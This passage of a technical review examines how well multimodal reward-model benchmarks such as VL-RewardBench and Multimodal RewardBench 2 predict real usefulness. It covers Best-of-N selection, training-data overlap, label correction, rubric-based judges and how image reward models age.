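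This version better handles overlap between the benchmark and the tests. ISG-Bench supplies 421 of the benchmark's 1,000 interleaved pairs, so Hu and colleagues left those pairs out when they calculated the correlation for that task. The other three tests are not among the benchmark's sources. They also excluded GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges because many benchmarks use these models to score results, and a judge has an unfair advantage when a similar model scores the answers it picks.

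The sample is still only seven judges, and at that size a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.97. Eight high correlations, from four tasks with two models each, are more convincing than one, but they are not independent because they use the same judges. General ability could explain these correlations too.

The judges chose by knockout tournament, in which the winner of each comparison goes on to the next round. Eight candidates require three rounds. If a judge recognises the best candidate with probability p in each comparison, and its errors are independent, that candidate wins the tournament with probability p³. The probability is 22% for p = 0.6 and 34% for p = 0.7, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. A ten-point difference in accuracy on pairs can therefore produce a larger relative difference in how often the judge selects the best candidate.

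In Best-of-N, all the candidates for a prompt come from one model, so the relevant accuracy is on pairs of outputs from the same model. On the generation tasks, judges were less accurate on these pairs than on pairs from different models. Same-model accuracy should predict Best-of-N results better than the overall score does, and Hu and colleagues already have the data to check this.

### A reward model trained on edited captions

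*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* tests the small scoring heads described in the previous section, which sit on frozen vision-language models, usually from the Qwen3-VL family. To score a response, a head takes the model's internal activations at one intermediate layer, averages them over the response's tokens, and adds up the resulting numbers with a set of weights. For an image x, a prompt q and a response y, the score is

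$$s(x,q,y) = w^{\top}\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t,$$

where h_t is the list of activations at token t, |y| is the number of tokens and w is the list of weights. Training changes only w, the linear head.

The head learns from web captions paired with altered copies, without human labels. About half of the alterations change one word that describes a colour, number, size or position. Others change every such word, replace the end of the caption with the end of another, shuffle and drop sentences, or substitute the caption of a different image. The researchers used Multimodal RewardBench to choose the layer, so only the other benchmarks are independent tests. On one model, the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer.

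On VL-RewardBench, the head for the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% overall, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. Such a simple head also makes it possible to work out what training teaches it. Let d be the difference between the averaged activations of an original caption and an altered one. With a fixed penalty of strength λ on large weights, the best weights satisfy

$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*\top} d)\, d\big],$$

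where β is a constant that scales the scores. The σ term is the probability that the head assigns to the wrong order. The weights therefore point along the average difference between original and altered captions, and pairs that the head still finds difficult count most. A different mix of alterations gives a different average, and so a different head. The training algorithm used in the experiments does not solve exactly this problem, so the formula is only a guide to the heads it produced.

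Two different heads can still get the same benchmark score. Suppose the activations had two dimensions, and the heads had weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). On benchmark pairs with differences of (1, 1) and (3, −1), both heads score the preferred response higher. On a pair with a difference of (1, −1), the first head gives a margin of +1 and the second a margin of −1, so they rank the two responses in opposite orders.

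The researchers produced such a case with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a caption matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter of altered captions that lowered CLIP's score most and another on the quarter that lowered it least. The two heads had these accuracies:

| Test | One head | The other head |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
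| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The 6.4-point gap on hallucination is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap on reasoning, which goes the other way, is based on fewer pairs and is less certain. With a larger model, the gap on hallucination shrank to 4.4 points.

The paper concludes that a benchmark score does not determine which reward model has learned. This is right about a single average, but VL-RewardBench's hallucination category did separate the heads, a difference that did not show in the averages. The mean of the hallucination and reasoning scores is 67.7% for one head and 67.6% for the other, so even the macro average could fail to show the difference unless the heads differ on general pairs. A developer who needs a reward model for captions should look at the category closest to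 that use.

### Choosing among sixteen real answers

For Best-of-N, Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters generated 16 candidate answers for each of 2,500 prompts. The prompts included 500 hard questions that Claude generated about photographs. The table shows how often each selection method picked a correct answer.

| Selector | Answers from the 2B model | Answers from the 8B model |
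|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Untrained 2B model's probability for each answer | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| 2B head | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| 8B head | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Oracle | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The 8B head scored 5.6 points higher than the 2B head on the five comparable categories of Multimodal RewardBench and slightly higher on VL-RewardBench (68.2% to 66.9%). It also selected better answers than the 2B head when choosing among the 2B model's answers, but worse ones when choosing among the 8B model's. The reversal amounts to 18 of 500 questions, and each selector was run only once, so it could be partly chance. Still, a lead of more than five points on Multimodal RewardBench did not consistently result in better answer selection.

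Training the head also helped little. On the 8B model's answers, the 2B head was not significantly better than using the untrained model's probability for each answer, which needs no preference data.

The candidate answers made more difference than the choice of head. When the 8B model was wrong on these questions, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so majority vote gained only 2 points over a random pick, while both heads gained much more. On MathVista and MMMU, two existing tests of image reasoning, agreement among the answers was a good sign of correctness, and majority vote beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points. MMMU-Pro was derived from MMMU, so a majority-vote baseline would be particularly informative in Li and colleagues' experiment.

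Captions can't be chosen by vote, because no two are the same. The researchers scored them with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the photograph. The figures below are the percentages of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photograph, so lower is better. The greedy caption is the one a model writes when it always takes the most likely next token.

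| Captions | Greedy caption | 8B head's pick | Retrained head's pick | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt set, 2B model | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| First prompt set, 8B model | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| Second prompt set, 2B model | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| Second prompt set, 8B model | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

The 8B head's picks averaged 39.7%, about the same as random picks (39.1%) and worse than the greedy captions. Yet every scorer, including this head, ranked a real caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. The score difference between original and copy was small compared with the differences among the 16 real captions, so recognising planted errors did not help the heads find the most truthful caption.

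### Retraining on the generator's own errors

The retrained head in the table learned from a different kind of pair. The researchers took candidates that the two Qwen3-VL models had written and paired a correct one with a wrong one for the same prompt. They checked captions automatically with CHAIR and used a program to compare answers to questions with the known answers. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from MathVista and MMMU.

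The share of captions that mentioned objects missing from the image was 5.1 points lower among the retrained head's picks than among the greedy captions, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 7.1 points. However, the retrained head was less accurate than the head it replaced, both on VL-RewardBench overall (61.5% compared with 67.9%) and on the hallucination pairs (68.8% compared with 76.9%). Retraining thus made the head better at avoiding hallucinations in the captions it was meant to rank, even though it got worse at judging them in the benchmark.

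The training pairs came from the same pools of candidates as the test, which could inflate the result. A version trained without any pairs from the second prompt set still improved by 4.1 points on that set, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.9. This shows transfer to new prompts more than to a new task, because the head had trained on 511 caption pairs from the first set, although the paper describes the second set as a task on which the head had never trained.

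CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final score. It recognises only certain objects, and a less detailed caption is less likely to name an object that isn't in the image. The result therefore doesn't show that the chosen captions were more accurate in other respects or equally informative. The improvement closed only about a sixth of the gap between the greedy captions and the oracle.

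Training on a generator's own errors can lower a benchmark score, but it doesn't always. The retrained head scored slightly higher than before on the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (53.9% compared with 53.3%), although the paper's abstract reports lower scores on every reward benchmark. With a four-billion-parameter model, continuing to train the old head on checked pairs raised its VL-RewardBench score from 68.0% to 69.0%.

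A similar experiment with generated images gave weaker evidence in the same direction. When choosing among 12 images per prompt, a head trained on automatically checked images picked one that met the prompt 5.4 points more often than random choice did. The interval is wide, from 0.5 to 10.3 points, because there were only 160 prompts. The 2B head trained on edited captions did 6.5 points worse than random choice.

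All these results come from one research group and from very small heads. The frozen 32B model scored 64.6% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 when prompted as a judge, while the head built on it scored 59.9%, so the head does not use all the relevant information in the model. A full judge's benchmark accuracy might carry over to new candidates more reliably.

### Why the correlations and the exceptions can both be real

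The experiments compared different ranges of judges. In Li and colleagues' main results, macro averages run from 33.9% to 62.5%, and over a range that wide a better score probably does mean a better judge. The 2B and 8B heads are only 1.3 points apart on VL-RewardBench. If r is the correlation over a wide range, and a narrower group has only a fraction u of the original spread, the correlation within that group is

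$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}},$$

provided that the scatter around the line stays the same. A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.38 when u is one fifth. A benchmark could therefore predict usefulness well from 35% to 65% and still say little about which of two judges at 60% and 62% to use.

The retrained head's VL-RewardBench score fell by 6.4 points, more than three standard errors, while its picks improved. A narrow range can't explain this. The more likely explanation is where the errors come from. The rejected responses in VL-RewardBench contain planted mistakes or mistakes made by other models, while a Best-of-N selector has to rank the mistakes of one particular generator. Edited captions resemble the benchmark's planted errors more than they resemble a current model's mistakes, so training on them could raise the score without improving selection.

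The ordinary reward model that Li, Wen and colleagues trained on RLHF-V fits this explanation. It did well on pairs from that dataset, but using it to select a chat model's answers lowered the chat model's score on another test.

How well a benchmark score predicts usefulness also depends on the kind of answer being judged. On MMMU-Pro and EMMA, a judge can use its own knowledge to recognise a correct answer, whoever wrote it. Given 16 long captions of one photograph, most of which may contain some error, it has to find the one with the fewest errors. High accuracy on pairs with one clear winner is weaker evidence that it can do this.

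A reasonable way to use these benchmarks is to rule out judges with clearly low scores, then compare the rest on candidate responses from the model they will be used with. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect large differences. The comparison should include majority vote and a random pick, since a reward model that can't beat them isn't worth running.

### What happens when a reward model trains another model

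Research on text gives better evidence about correlations because it covers many more reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, one of them correct, so guessing scores 25% on these. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which avoids the overlap in Li and colleagues' experiment.

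For Best-of-N, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers by one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark scores and Best-of-N results was 0.87. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91, much narrower than the intervals from six or seven judges. It may be somewhat too narrow, because many of the models are variants that the same team trained.

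Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but between benchmark scores of 49.8 and 68.5, a higher score brought no clear benefit. Reward models in that range led to averages around 60.3, which a simpler training method achieves with the same preference data.

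Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had started from a different model than the one being trained, hardly improved the language model. Results also got worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the reward model.

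Accuracy was also an incomplete guide in other text studies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it in a synthetic setting. They also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models and had the public vote on the results. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models.

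Accuracy measures only which of two responses scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a language model gives two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have the same accuracy and would pick the same response in Best-of-N sampling. But training pushes the language model toward a response according to how far its score is above the average, which is 0.01 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Unless the algorithm rescales the scores, the language model learns far more slowly from the first reward model. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) for this effect. That paper also warns that accuracy on a benchmark's responses may be misleading, because training applies the reward model only to what the language model currently writes.

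Training is also more likely than a choice among a few responses to turn up bad responses that a reward model scores highly. Adding candidates raises the chance that one is good, but also the chance that a bad one gets a high score. Frick and colleagues therefore draw 32 responses to each prompt from a single model and measure how the quality of the reward model's pick changes as the number of candidates grows. They chose 32 partly because selecting among that many responses shifts a model's output about as far as PPO does. On a programming test, many reward models' picks got worse once the number of candidates passed a certain point. Both multimodal experiments used eight candidates, so they test reward models less severely.

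There is less evidence from training with multimodal reward models. Zang and colleagues used PPO with their own reward model, but testing whether benchmark scores predict the result requires training the same chat model with several reward models that have different scores. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* includes a small comparison using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the 2B model on pairs of its own answers, chosen in three ways.

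| Training pairs | Captions with a missing object | Share of mentioned objects that are missing | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Highest and lowest score from the 8B head | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |
| Correct and wrong according to automatic checks | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |
| Two random answers | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |

The pairs chosen by the head look best in the first column, but they also made the captions 7% shorter, which leaves less room for mistakes. The automatic checks did best on the share of objects. Random pairs, whose "preferred" answer was arbitrary, achieved more than half of the head's improvement in the first column. The paper concludes that it has not shown that the way the pairs were chosen had any effect. The training was short and changed the model little, so a difference between good and bad reward models might still appear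 with more training.

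## Do the hard examples stay hard as judges improve?

The best overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 67.2% in November 2024 to 83.5% in 2026. Most of the rise comes from reward models trained to judge. General models that are only prompted to judge have hardly improved on the pairs chosen because small models misjudged them. On the image tasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the best published scores have barely changed since December 2025.

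Critic training, which uses examples to teach a model to judge, gave the first large gains. Li and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA-OneVision-7B trained this way, called LLaVA-Critic. These versions gained 14.7 and 9.2 points over the original model, which had scored well below chance.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a way to train judges without human labels. A model writes responses that are meant to differ in quality, judges them with written reasoning, and trains on the judgments that match the intended order. This raised Llama-3.2-11B's score on VL-RewardBench from 38% to 51%. Li and colleagues had measured 42.9% for the same model without this training, and from that baseline the gain would be about 8 points instead of 13. The final score is also about what guessing would achieve.

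### Prompted and trained judges on VL-RewardBench

*DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its reward model with earlier ones. The table combines that paper's figures with the best original result. The figures for the newer models are from the public version of the benchmark, which has 1,247 pairs instead of 1,250.

| Judge | Type | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average | Overall |
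|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Prompted | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 62.5 | 67.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | Prompted | 68.1 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted | 52.5 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | Trained | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 70.0 | 65.8 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Trained | 51.4 | 82.9 | 61.8 | 65.4 | 73.0 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Trained | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
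| MR. Judge | Trained | 68.7 | 83.2 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| BaseReward | Trained | 68.6 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| DT2IT-MRM | Trained | 63.0 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 83.5 |

The filtered pairs have stayed hard for prompted judges. GPT-5.2 is more than a year newer than Gemini-1.5-Pro, but its overall lead of 3 points is within the sampling error, and it does no better on hallucinations. Its clear improvement is on the reasoning pairs, which never went through the filter.

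Small models have changed more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 42.0% on the hallucination pairs, compared with 19.1% for its predecessor, which was used to filter the examples. The newer model still picks the wrong response more often than the right one.

Three trained models, UnifiedReward-Think, Skywork-VL Reward and MR. Judge, reach at least 80% on hallucinations but only 61% to 62% on reasoning, where GPT-4o scored 70.5% in 2024. Their progress is mainly on hallucinations, where the examples come from collections that are also commonly used as training data.

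BaseReward's category scores imply an overall accuracy of about 86%, but its reported overall accuracy is 82.2%. BaseReward is ahead of DT2IT-MRM on both averages if the category scores are right, but trails it by 1.3 points if the overall figure is right. Zhang and colleagues point out the inconsistency but could not rerun BaseReward because its developers have not released it.

The original evaluation of R1-Reward, a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, always put the preferred response first, so a judge that always picked the first response would have scored 100%. In a rerun, R1-Reward scored 50.8%. This score may understate how well it judges, since many of its replies fell into repetitive loops and contained no verdict that the software could extract.

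### What the training of DT2IT-MRM changed

DT2IT-MRM is a scalar reward model built on Qwen3-VL-8B and trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. What Zhang and colleagues changed is the data. They made 337,000 new preference pairs in four steps:

1. One model, drawn at random from a group of six, writes several responses to a question with a known answer. Because both responses usually have the same author, style is less likely to predict the label.
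2. GPT-5.2 receives the known answer and scores all the responses together on six qualities, such as accuracy and completeness.
3. If every response is poor, a commercial model that can see the answer writes a better one. If every response is good, the original model writes a worse one from an image with added noise.
4. GPT-5.2 scores each response again on its own. A pair enters the training set only if both rounds of scoring put the same response ahead, which removes many preferences that depend on position.

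GPT-5.2 scores 13 points lower than the model trained on the data it labelled. One reason may be that GPT-5.2 had the right answers while labelling but not during the test.

The researchers also converted 133,000 human preferences between generated images into training examples. The reward model receives both images and the prompt, and learns to score a true sentence, such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2", above its opposite.

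Finally, they added five public collections: RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID, WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF. They used several reward models to estimate how strongly each pair supported its label. Among the pairs whose estimate contradicted the label, they flipped the labels of the half with the more extreme estimates. They then kept every pair where their own model agreed with the label, and had a group of general models vote on the rest.

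In failure-based selection, Li and colleagues looked for hard examples among pairs whose labels models contradict, while Zhang and colleagues looked for wrong labels among such pairs. Both are partly right, because human checkers discarded three quarters of the contradicted pairs and kept the rest. But flipping labels without a human check can make a correct label on a hard pair wrong and teach the reward model a mistake that other models share.

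The following accuracies show what each addition contributed.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs | 337,000 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 |
| Plus converted image preferences | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| Plus all five public collections, uncorrected | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 |
| Plus corrected RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback | 869,000 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 82.4 |
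| Plus corrected WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

The model scored 79.1% on VL-RewardBench before it trained on any of the benchmark's preference collections. This was 8.9 points above GPT-5.2, so training on the same sources can't explain most of its lead. Training on the public collections added another 4.4 points, but what that gain measures is less clear.

### Training on the benchmark's sources

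Zhang and colleagues removed training samples that overlapped with the benchmarks. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* provides the best evidence of how much such overlap matters. It scores models with and without the 326 VL-RewardBench pairs that also appear in RLAIF-V.

The paper compares two models with two billion parameters each. The language network of one was trained on 15,000 RLAIF-V pairs, while only a small scoring head was trained in the other, using captions with one altered word.

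| Test pairs | Trained on RLAIF-V | Trained on altered captions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,247 | 73.5% | 70.9% |
| The 921 not in RLAIF-V | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| The 326 shared pairs (calculated from the rows above) | 76% | 60% |

Leaving out the shared pairs lowers the RLAIF-V model's score by less than a point but reverses the order of the two models. The shared pairs are unusually hard for the other model, which has not seen them, so its score rises when they are removed, and the gap between the models changes much more than the RLAIF-V model's score does. The 2-point gap on the remaining pairs could be due to chance.

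Removing training pairs that are identical to benchmark pairs still leaves related ones in the training data. The same photograph may appear with another question, and text cues like the ones Li, Wen and colleagues found can appear throughout a collection. A stricter check would remove a whole source from training and then score the model on the benchmark pairs from that source.

InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward shows how hard it is to infer overlap between training data and the benchmark from scores alone. Zang and colleagues trained it on WildVision and VLFeedback, the two sources of the general pairs, and it scores 84.7% on those pairs, 16 points more than any other model in the table. They also trained it on RLAIF-V, but it scores only 62.5% on hallucinations.

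A high score also limits how many of the benchmark's labels can be wrong, if the errors follow no pattern that a model could learn. DT2IT-MRM agrees with 91.3% of the hallucination labels, so in that case at most about 9% of them are wrong. GPT-5.2 disagrees with 28% of the labels, so most of those disagreements must be its own mistakes. If the label errors do follow a pattern from the source collections, a model trained on those collections could have learned to repeat them, and the 9% limit may not hold.

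Scores also depend on how a judge gives its verdict. An untrained Qwen3-VL-2B scores 59.8% on the hallucination pairs when the test checks which response it assigns the higher probability. Llama-3.2-90B, a far larger model, scores 57.3% when prompted to compare the responses. Li and colleagues selected these pairs based on the failures of prompted judges, so a method that doesn't ask for a verdict may avoid some of the habits that made those judges fail. This may also explain part of scalar models' advantage over prompted judges.

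### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

The hard examples do not stay hard for some trained judges. UnifiedReward-Think scores 2.8 points above GPT-5.2 on VL-RewardBench but 13.2 points below it on Multimodal RewardBench (62.1% against GPT-5.2's 75.3%). Between the same two benchmarks, BaseReward goes from 12 points ahead of GPT-5.2 to 2.5 behind, and Skywork-VL Reward goes from 2.9 ahead to 0.9 behind. DT2IT-MRM is ahead on both, but its lead falls from 13.3 points to 4.

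Its lead on Multimodal RewardBench is also uneven. It scores 79.5% on the correctness of general answers, compared with 60.7% for GPT-5.2, and 87.0% on mathematics, compared with 78.2%. But it scores only 52.6% on code, which is close to guessing and 10 points below GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of code in their preference data. A developer who needs a judge for programming answers would therefore do better with GPT-5.2, despite its lower average.

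Prompted models have improved slowly on both benchmarks. On Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-5.2 scores 2.5 points higher than GPT-4o when both scores weight the categories by size. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* gives GPT-4o's weighted score as 72.8%. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-4o at 70.8%, which would make the gain 4.5 points, but that figure is the simple mean of its seven category scores.

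The training experiments suggest why gains on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Adding the corrected public collections raised the VL-RewardBench score by 4.4 points but left the Multimodal RewardBench score unchanged. Adding MM-RLHF data together with WildVision-Battle raised the MM-RLHF-RewardBench score by 7 points, but that benchmark has only 170 samples, so the gain is about 12 samples.

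The pattern is clearer in models trained on a single collection. A reward model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. Another, trained on 83,000 RLAIF-V pairs, scored 77.9% on VL-RewardBench and 71.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. Training on the same number of newly made pairs gave a slightly lower score on VL-RewardBench (76.3%), which shares sources with RLAIF-V, and a much higher one on Multimodal RewardBench (79.1%).

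The same result could occur if a model trained on RLAIF-V learns to find false details in long descriptions, a skill that VL-RewardBench tests heavily and Multimodal RewardBench does not. To distinguish this skill from learned cues, researchers need new hallucination pairs made with photographs and models outside the public collections. If the model keeps its advantage on these pairs, it has learned something about hallucinations in general.

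DT2IT-MRM has support from outside the preference benchmarks. When it picked the best of four answers from each of three chat models, it raised their scores more than either of two older reward models did, in all nine combinations of chat model and test.

### Newer judges on Multimodal RewardBench 2

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested later judges on two of the four tasks, text-to-image generation and image editing. Among prompted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.8% on generation and 71.7% on editing, GPT-5.4 scored 67.5% and 68.5%, and the open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 72.7% and 73.7%. All three scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which Hu and colleagues had originally measured at 74.4% and 74.9%.

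Kan and colleagues also list Gemini 3.1 Pro with exactly those two scores. The match on both tasks suggests that they reused the older model's scores, so the row is doubtful evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scores 3 to 5 points lower than GPT-5, though the two papers used different prompts. Qwen3-VL-235B's scores differ between the papers by 4.6 points on text-to-image pairs and are identical on editing. Neither *RubricRM* nor *DT2IT-MRM* tests the general models released in summer and autumn 2026.

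The main change is that much smaller trained models now come close to the best commercial judge. The nine-billion-parameter versions of RubricRM score 72.0% on text-to-image pairs and 75.4% on editing. They use written criteria that differ from prompt to prompt. For each prompt, the model writes a rubric with several aspects, a weight w_i for each, and a description of what each score from 0 to 4 means. It then scores both images and adds up the weighted scores:

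$$S(I) = \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a shop sign with a given text, and the weights are 0.5 for spelling, 0.3 for layout and 0.2 for realism. An image with scores of 4, 2 and 2 gets 3.0, which ties with an image with scores of 2, 4 and 4. If the weight on spelling rises to 0.6 and the weight on layout falls to 0.2, the first image wins by 3.2 to 2.8, so choosing the weights is part of the judgment.

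To create training examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the human preference and wrote a rubric and scores that led to it. The researchers discarded examples whose totals contradicted the human choice. After training on the remaining examples, the model went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching the reference scores on each aspect. With Δ as the score of one image minus that of the other, the reward was

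$$R = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i\left(1-\frac{|\Delta_i^{\text{model}}-\Delta_i^{\text{reference}}|}{8}\right).$$

The factor φ is 1 if the model and the reference favour the same image on that aspect, 0.6 if only one of them has a tie, and 0.1 if they favour different images. If the reference scores one image 2 points higher and the model scores it 1 point higher, the aspect's score is 0.875 before weighting. If the model scores that image 1 point lower instead, the aspect's score is about 0.06.

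Imitating the written examples produced most of the improvement. On editing, it raised the nine-billion-parameter model from 64.4% to 73.8%, and reinforcement learning then added 1.6 points. On text-to-image pairs, imitation added 3.4 points and reinforcement learning added 1.7.

Training data may still overlap with this benchmark, but the problem is smaller than on VL-RewardBench. Kan and colleagues trained on EvalMuse-40K, and Hu and colleagues took some of their prompts from EvalMuse. Hu and colleagues generated new images for the benchmark, so a model that had seen a prompt in training would not have seen the same pair.

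### How image reward models age

On the text-to-image pairs, the reward models ImageReward and HPSv3 both score below Qwen3-VL-32B, which reaches 64.1% with only a prompt. ImageReward scores 54.0%, which Hu and colleagues tentatively attribute to its training on the output of older image generators. HPSv3, a newer model, scores 60.2%.

Preference training helped the models that received it, but human preferences account for perhaps 2 points of HPSv3's advantage over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it starts from. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 50.4% when prompted, and HPSv3 scores almost 10 points higher. VQAScore, which uses the same model's probabilities without any preference training, reaches 58.3%. The rest of HPSv3's advantage may come from scoring images without a written verdict.

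Kan and colleagues' results allow a more direct check of the ageing explanation, because they ran many of the same judges on GenAI-Bench, a set of about 1,700 comparisons from 2024. (It is a different test from the GenAI-Bench that Hu and colleagues used for Best-of-N.)

| Judge | Type | GenAI-Bench, 2024 | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Trained | 68.8 | 55.0 |
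| PickScore | Trained | 70.0 | 57.6 |
| HPSv3 | Trained | 70.9 | 60.2 |
| RubricRM, 9B | Trained | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Prompted | 66.2 | 72.7 |

HPSv2 beats GPT-5.4 by 4.6 points on the 2024 comparisons but loses by 12.5 on the newer ones. If the older reward models were simply weaker judges, they should trail on both, so this result supports Hu and colleagues' explanation.

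Besides newer images, Multimodal RewardBench 2 has harder prompts, some of which require reasoning or accurate text in the image, and its filter dropped the easiest pairs. An older model may fail because it can't understand the prompt, even if it judges the quality of new images well. Researchers could separate the effects of images and prompts by having old and new generators respond to both sets of prompts and asking people to compare the results. If HPSv2 does well on new images made from old prompts, its errors come from the harder prompts.

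RubricRM does well on both tests. Its training data include new images from ten generators, including GPT-Image and Seedream-5.0, but it also starts from a newer model, so its results don't show how much the new images helped.

### What renewal would take

A new edition of VL-RewardBench would first need new source data. Developers now routinely train on the old collections, and removing exact duplicates still leaves the collections' patterns in the training data. New photographs and questions, with responses from current models, would also test judges on the mistakes they encounter in use. Keeping part of the set private would delay further overlap with training data.

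The filter models need replacing too, but stronger ones make the human check more important because more of the pairs they select have wrong labels. Suppose again that 5% of the labels in a pool are wrong. If a strong filter model contradicts 95% of the wrong labels and 4% of the right ones, about 56% of the pairs it selects have wrong labels, compared with 30% in the earlier example with weaker models.

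For disagreement filtering, replacing judges that were close to guessing would remove more of the easy pairs.

Human labels are the main cost. Hu and colleagues collected about 17,700 individual judgments to obtain 3,000 generation pairs. The annotators earned $85 an hour, so if each judgment took five minutes, their pay would come to about $125,000. Replacing the pairs for one task at a time would spread the cost over time.

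Checking the labels of an existing test takes less work and can change its scores considerably. Kan and colleagues asked three experts to relabel GenAI-Bench and kept only the comparisons where all three agreed with the original label. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, and HPSv2's from 68.8% to 78.1%. The check removed ambiguous comparisons as well as wrong labels, so these gains do not measure label noise alone.

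Because scores can shift this much without any change in the judges, an edition with new pairs needs a way to compare its scores with the old one's. Running the same judges on both editions would show how much harder or easier the new pairs are, and whether a new model's score reflects better judgment or an easier test.
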